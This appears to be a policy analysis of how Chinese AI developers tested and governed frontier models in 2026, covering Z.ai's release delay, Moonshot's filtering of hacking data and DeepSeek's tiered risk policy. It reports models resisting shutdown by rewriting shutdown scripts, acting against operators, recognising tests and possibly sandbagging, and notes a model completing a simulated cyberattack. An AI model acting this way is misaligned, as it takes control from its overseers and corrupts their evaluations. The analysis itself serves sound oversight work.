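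Both groups warned that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested. Concordia AI saw this frequently in its standard scenarios for shutdown resistance and for agents that act against their operators. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the true failure rates are higher than 39 or 40 percent. They could also be lower, if a model treats an artificial scenario as a puzzle and does things that it would not do in real work. The shutdown results are therefore a poor basis for predicting how often a DeepSeek model will misbehave in ordinary use.

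Test recognition probably matters less for hacking. A model cannot complete a 32-step attack without the necessary skill, even if it recognizes the test. A model could deliberately underperform, however, so a capability result is safest to read as a minimum. The finding that Kimi K3 can sometimes complete the simulated attack is therefore more reliable than the finding that V4.1 Flash usually leaves the shutdown software alone.

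### From a model's behaviour to its developer's conduct

These results reveal much less about the companies than about the models. Kimi K3's willingness to attempt attacks is equally consistent with Moonshot never having tested for it and with Moonshot having tested, seen that the model was well behind the American leaders and decided that the risk was acceptable. Only Moonshot's records or staff could settle which happened. DeepSeek's improvement between April and August probably reflects deliberate safety work, because refusals and resistance to jailbreaks rarely improve so much by accident. But the test cannot establish whether DeepSeek measured dangerous capabilities itself or had a threshold at which it would have held the model back.

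The outside tests also do little to show whether the companies test mainly to satisfy the regulator. To check that, an evaluator would have to ask the same model both for content that Chinese law forbids and for help with weapons or hacking, then compare the refusals. The tests of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek focused on severe risks and did not include this comparison.

The timing of these tests limits how much they can protect the public. Fangcun AI could test V4.1 Flash only after its release, and Concordia AI published its report on V4 Pro more than three months after the date in that version's name. Findings this late can only warn users and improve the next model. The institutes tested Kimi K3 before its parameters were public, so Moonshot had a few days in which it could have delayed their release.

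In November 2026, Tencent worked with the safety firms Alice and Fangcun AI to test its Hy4 model before release, Stan reported. Testing before release is better because the results can still affect the decision to release. DeepSeek paid for an assessment of V4 Pro that it had no power to block, which was more openness than the December 2024 pledge it signed required. However, it let outsiders judge the model only after it had decided to release it.

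## How the companies acted as their models grew stronger

Delaying a release or making a model less capable is better evidence of a company's priorities than signing a pledge, because the company may lose customers or prestige by doing so, while it can sign a pledge without changing anything it does. Between August and December 2026, as Chinese models became much better at hacking, Z.ai and Moonshot each made such a choice, and DeepSeek published rules that could force it to make one. These are only three cases, and they are public because the companies announced them. A developer that withheld a dangerous model without saying so, or released one untested, would probably not appear in this record.

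### Compliance with the pledges

Whether a Chinese company has signed a safety pledge has been a poor guide to its conduct. Singer, Elmgren and Guest found in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, whose central promise is a published safety framework, and that still appears to be true. Z.ai had no framework when the Future of Life Institute graded it in July 2026, and neither Z.ai nor the other Chinese signatories, MiniMax and 01.AI, seem to have published one since. DeepSeek has come closest of the Chinese companies, though it is not known to have signed the Seoul commitments. Moonshot, which gave up some of its newest model's hacking skill, is not listed as a signatory of either pledge.

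The Chinese pledge of December 2024 is harder to break because it requires so little. SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese safety disclosures ended on 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The count therefore excludes Moonshot's October model and DeepSeek's December policy. SemiAnalysis also acknowledged that companies might have run tests privately.

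In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of frontier risks but had not released the results. Chang and Hsiao relayed the report in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* and added that the evaluation's scope and timing were unknown. If the sources were right, DeepSeek chose not to disclose its testing, so its silence did not mean that it had done none. A single report based on unnamed sources can't establish how good the tests were or whether other Chinese developers also test without publishing the results.

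### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back its weights for about two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, it scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai had trained the model on cyber tasks to build this ability. During the delay, it planned to test and strengthen the model's safety controls while selected security partners tried it in controlled settings.

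With its two-week delay, Z.ai gave up some of its speed advantage over American developers. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis of the release, estimated that Z.ai usually releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, and considered this speed probably the largest reason Chinese developers keep up with American ones. But Interconnects also reported that subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan could already use GLM-5.3 on the day of the announcement, whereas Axios described access as limited to the security partners. If Interconnects was right, Z.ai could earn money from the model for two weeks while no competitor could host it, and the delay was a smaller sacrifice than it seems.

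Z.ai published hacking scores at launch, which is more than most Chinese releases include, but it does not appear to have published the results of the safety evaluations it gave as a reason for waiting. In a statement quoted by Interconnects, Z.ai promised the full weights "once the necessary safety evaluations and release preparations are complete", which implies that release was only a matter of time. The quoted wording does not specify what result would have led Z.ai to withhold the weights or who would have made that decision, so outsiders can't tell whether any finding could have stopped the release.

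Z.ai screens requests and monitors the model's reasoning on its own service, but it acknowledged that its control ends once the weights are public. Interconnects concluded that this type of safety "barely matters" when open weights are on the way. This is a little too harsh, because a head start lets defenders repair some flaws before attackers get the same tool. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them high-severity or critical, and it offered to scan open-source projects' code. Still, two weeks is a short time to fix that many flaws.

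### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot trained its next model in the opposite way. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the simulated environments where the model practises tasks. The company kept general coding skills, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent.

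Moonshot therefore gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. The rest of the gain presumably came from general skill at writing code and finishing long tasks, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. This was still a real sacrifice, and a more durable one than Z.ai's delay, because every downloaded copy lacks the knowledge that the model never learned.

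Someone with the right data and enough computing power could probably put much of it back. Further training alone can improve a model, as it did when Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. Few attackers have Z.ai's resources, but attackers would also need a much smaller improvement.

Moonshot said it aims not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If the frontier includes closed models, this limit is loose, because it would allow an open-weight model far more dangerous than any earlier open-weight model as long as some closed model was better at hacking. Closed models were well ahead of Kimi K3 at hacking when the British and American institutes tested it. The filtering doesn't seem to have hurt Kimi K3.1 Pro's general standing. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and a month later the model led open-weight models on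 Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

One argument against removing hacking skill from models is that defenders need it. Axios reported that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after guardrails on American models blocked its requests. Z.ai was therefore not necessarily careless in training GLM-5.3 in hacking. A stronger criticism is that the company published no conditions for releasing the model.

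### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes the summary in detail. DeepSeek will place each unreleased model in one of three tiers for each of four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It compares the model with the strongest open-weight model available and with the leading closed models.

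| Tier | Level in a given risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, a test without guardrails, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally |

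DeepSeek must approve the release of a model's weights separately from the model's use on its own website and API. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release and can instead pause, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

The policy has firm parts and soft ones, and the four headings that SaferAI uses for safety frameworks help to separate them.

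DeepSeek is fairly specific about how to identify risks. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that the company defines loss of control as humans no longer being able to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model, and that the definition includes self-replication, deception, power-seeking and resistance to changed goals. Evaluators must establish what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. They must also test any model intended for open release with the service's guardrails switched off. This addresses the main weakness of R1's filter, which did not come with the downloaded model.

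**Setting thresholds.** The tiers depend on what competitors release. Suppose that on some scale of hacking ability the best open-weight model scores 60 and the best closed one 90. A DeepSeek model that scores 75 is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If a competitor then publishes an open-weight model that scores 80, the DeepSeek model drops to L1 and no longer needs approval, although it is as dangerous as before.

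One argument for this approach is that a model adds little danger if attackers can already download a better one. But if every developer reasoned this way, each release would make the next one easier to justify. DeepSeek must record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, which could catch this problem if evaluators give the cumulative contribution enough weight.

The red lines are meant to set a fixed limit. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek takes their categories from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI's framework but relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits. It also doesn't commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin, so outsiders would learn that DeepSeek considered an L3 model safe enough but couldn't check its reasoning.

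The stricter conditions might not have applied to DeepSeek's recent flagship, V4 Pro. Concordia AI found it less capable of harm than the best open-weight models in every area tested, so it would probably have been in L1, the lightest tier, throughout. Concordia AI also warned in the same assessment that lower dangerous capability does not mean lower risk in deployment (范, 2026, *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本*). A model with V4 Pro's record of rewriting shutdown scripts could pass through L1 unless the standard assessment catches the problem.

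**Treating risks.** DeepSeek describes three layers of protection: safety training and data filtering inside the model, guardrails on its own service, and separate measures for open weights. The third layer is the weakest because it consists mainly of model cards, licence and usage terms, and monitoring reports of problems after release, none of which physically prevents misuse. DeepSeek has released most of its weights under the MIT licence, which in its standard form does not restrict how people use the software, so any usage terms covering the four risks would have to be set outside that licence. For L2 models, DeepSeek does prioritise measures that still work after release. Moonshot's data filtering is one such measure.

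**Governance.** DeepSeek assigns responsibility more clearly than Z.ai does. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). DeepSeek also separates the people who evaluate models from those who manage releases. But the committee's members are all insiders, and some have an interest in releasing the model. The committee invites outside experts only when it considers this necessary, and no outside body has to approve a release.

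DeepSeek has promised to publish a model card with every general-purpose model, naming the risks assessed, summarising the results, including those of external tests, and giving the reasons for release. Outsiders will soon be able to check the next card for these details and see whether the summary includes figures or only general reassurance. American companies have already loosened some of their self-imposed safety rules, and 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubted whether companies will enforce such rules when they conflict with commercial interests.

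DeepSeek appears to be the only large Chinese developer to have published such a policy. Z.ai, Alibaba, Moonshot and ByteDance do not seem to have published anything similar.

### Law or conviction

Chinese law probably explains part of DeepSeek's policy. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued measures that require companies to set up AI ethics committees to review projects before they proceed. The draft required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that qualification, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). DeepSeek's new committee has nearly the same name as the measures, so it is probably at least partly a response to them. The measures do not explain the three tiers or DeepSeek's decision to publish them.

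The policy's wording shows European influence. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also uses the term "systemic risks" and lists almost the same four, with radiological and nuclear weapons added. DeepSeek could have taken the terms from the code, or from Concordia AI, which had used them in its assessment of V4 Pro a week earlier. There is no direct evidence that a European deadline prompted the policy.

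State guidance points the same way but is not binding. The national standards committee, TC260, made preventing loss of control part of one of the five principles in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) and warned about AI that improves itself. DeepSeek has responded to official pressure before. Chow reported in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that the company explained how it filters training data, and warned of hallucinations and abuse, while Beijing was stepping up oversight of the industry.

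A company may also act to prevent a new rule. By July 2026 the authorities were reportedly considering export restrictions on China's most advanced models, and in October they proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware. Developers who want to keep publishing weights have good reason to show that they can withhold dangerous ones. This could have motivated both Moonshot and DeepSeek, although Moonshot must have started filtering its data well before the October proposal. The safeguards would be just as useful if this were the motive, but the companies might relax them if the pressure eased.

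Alvin Wang Graylin reported after the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as compliance rather than as a research priority of their own (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Asia Society). The labs follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. Preventing loss of control over AI was largely absent from their priorities, and people close to the regulators described safety mainly as security and control of information. This supports the view that the companies test mainly for what the state checks.

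Paul Triolo, in the same collection, was more hopeful than Graylin. He saw a growing network of Chinese institutions able to evaluate frontier models and believed official thinking about safety had changed a great deal in a year. The two accounts are compatible, since Triolo wrote mostly about research bodies and Graylin about companies.

Several of Graylin's contacts blamed limited testing on American chip export controls, arguing that labs short of computing power are more likely to cut corners. This is plausible for expensive tests, such as long simulated attacks with many attempts. The argument is also convenient, because the request Graylin heard most often was to remove Chinese firms from American restriction lists. And a chip shortage can't explain why a company doesn't publish results it already has. Z.ai had enough computing power to train GLM-5.3 in hacking and to measure its hacking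 ability.

These conversations are weaker evidence than the companies' actions. Graylin did not name the people he spoke to or say how many there were, and those willing to talk to a visitor from an American institute may not be typical. He also spoke to them before Z.ai's delay, Moonshot's filtering and DeepSeek's policy. A lab that treated loss of control as someone else's responsibility in July could have changed its mind by December, or could have seen that the government was about to change its position.
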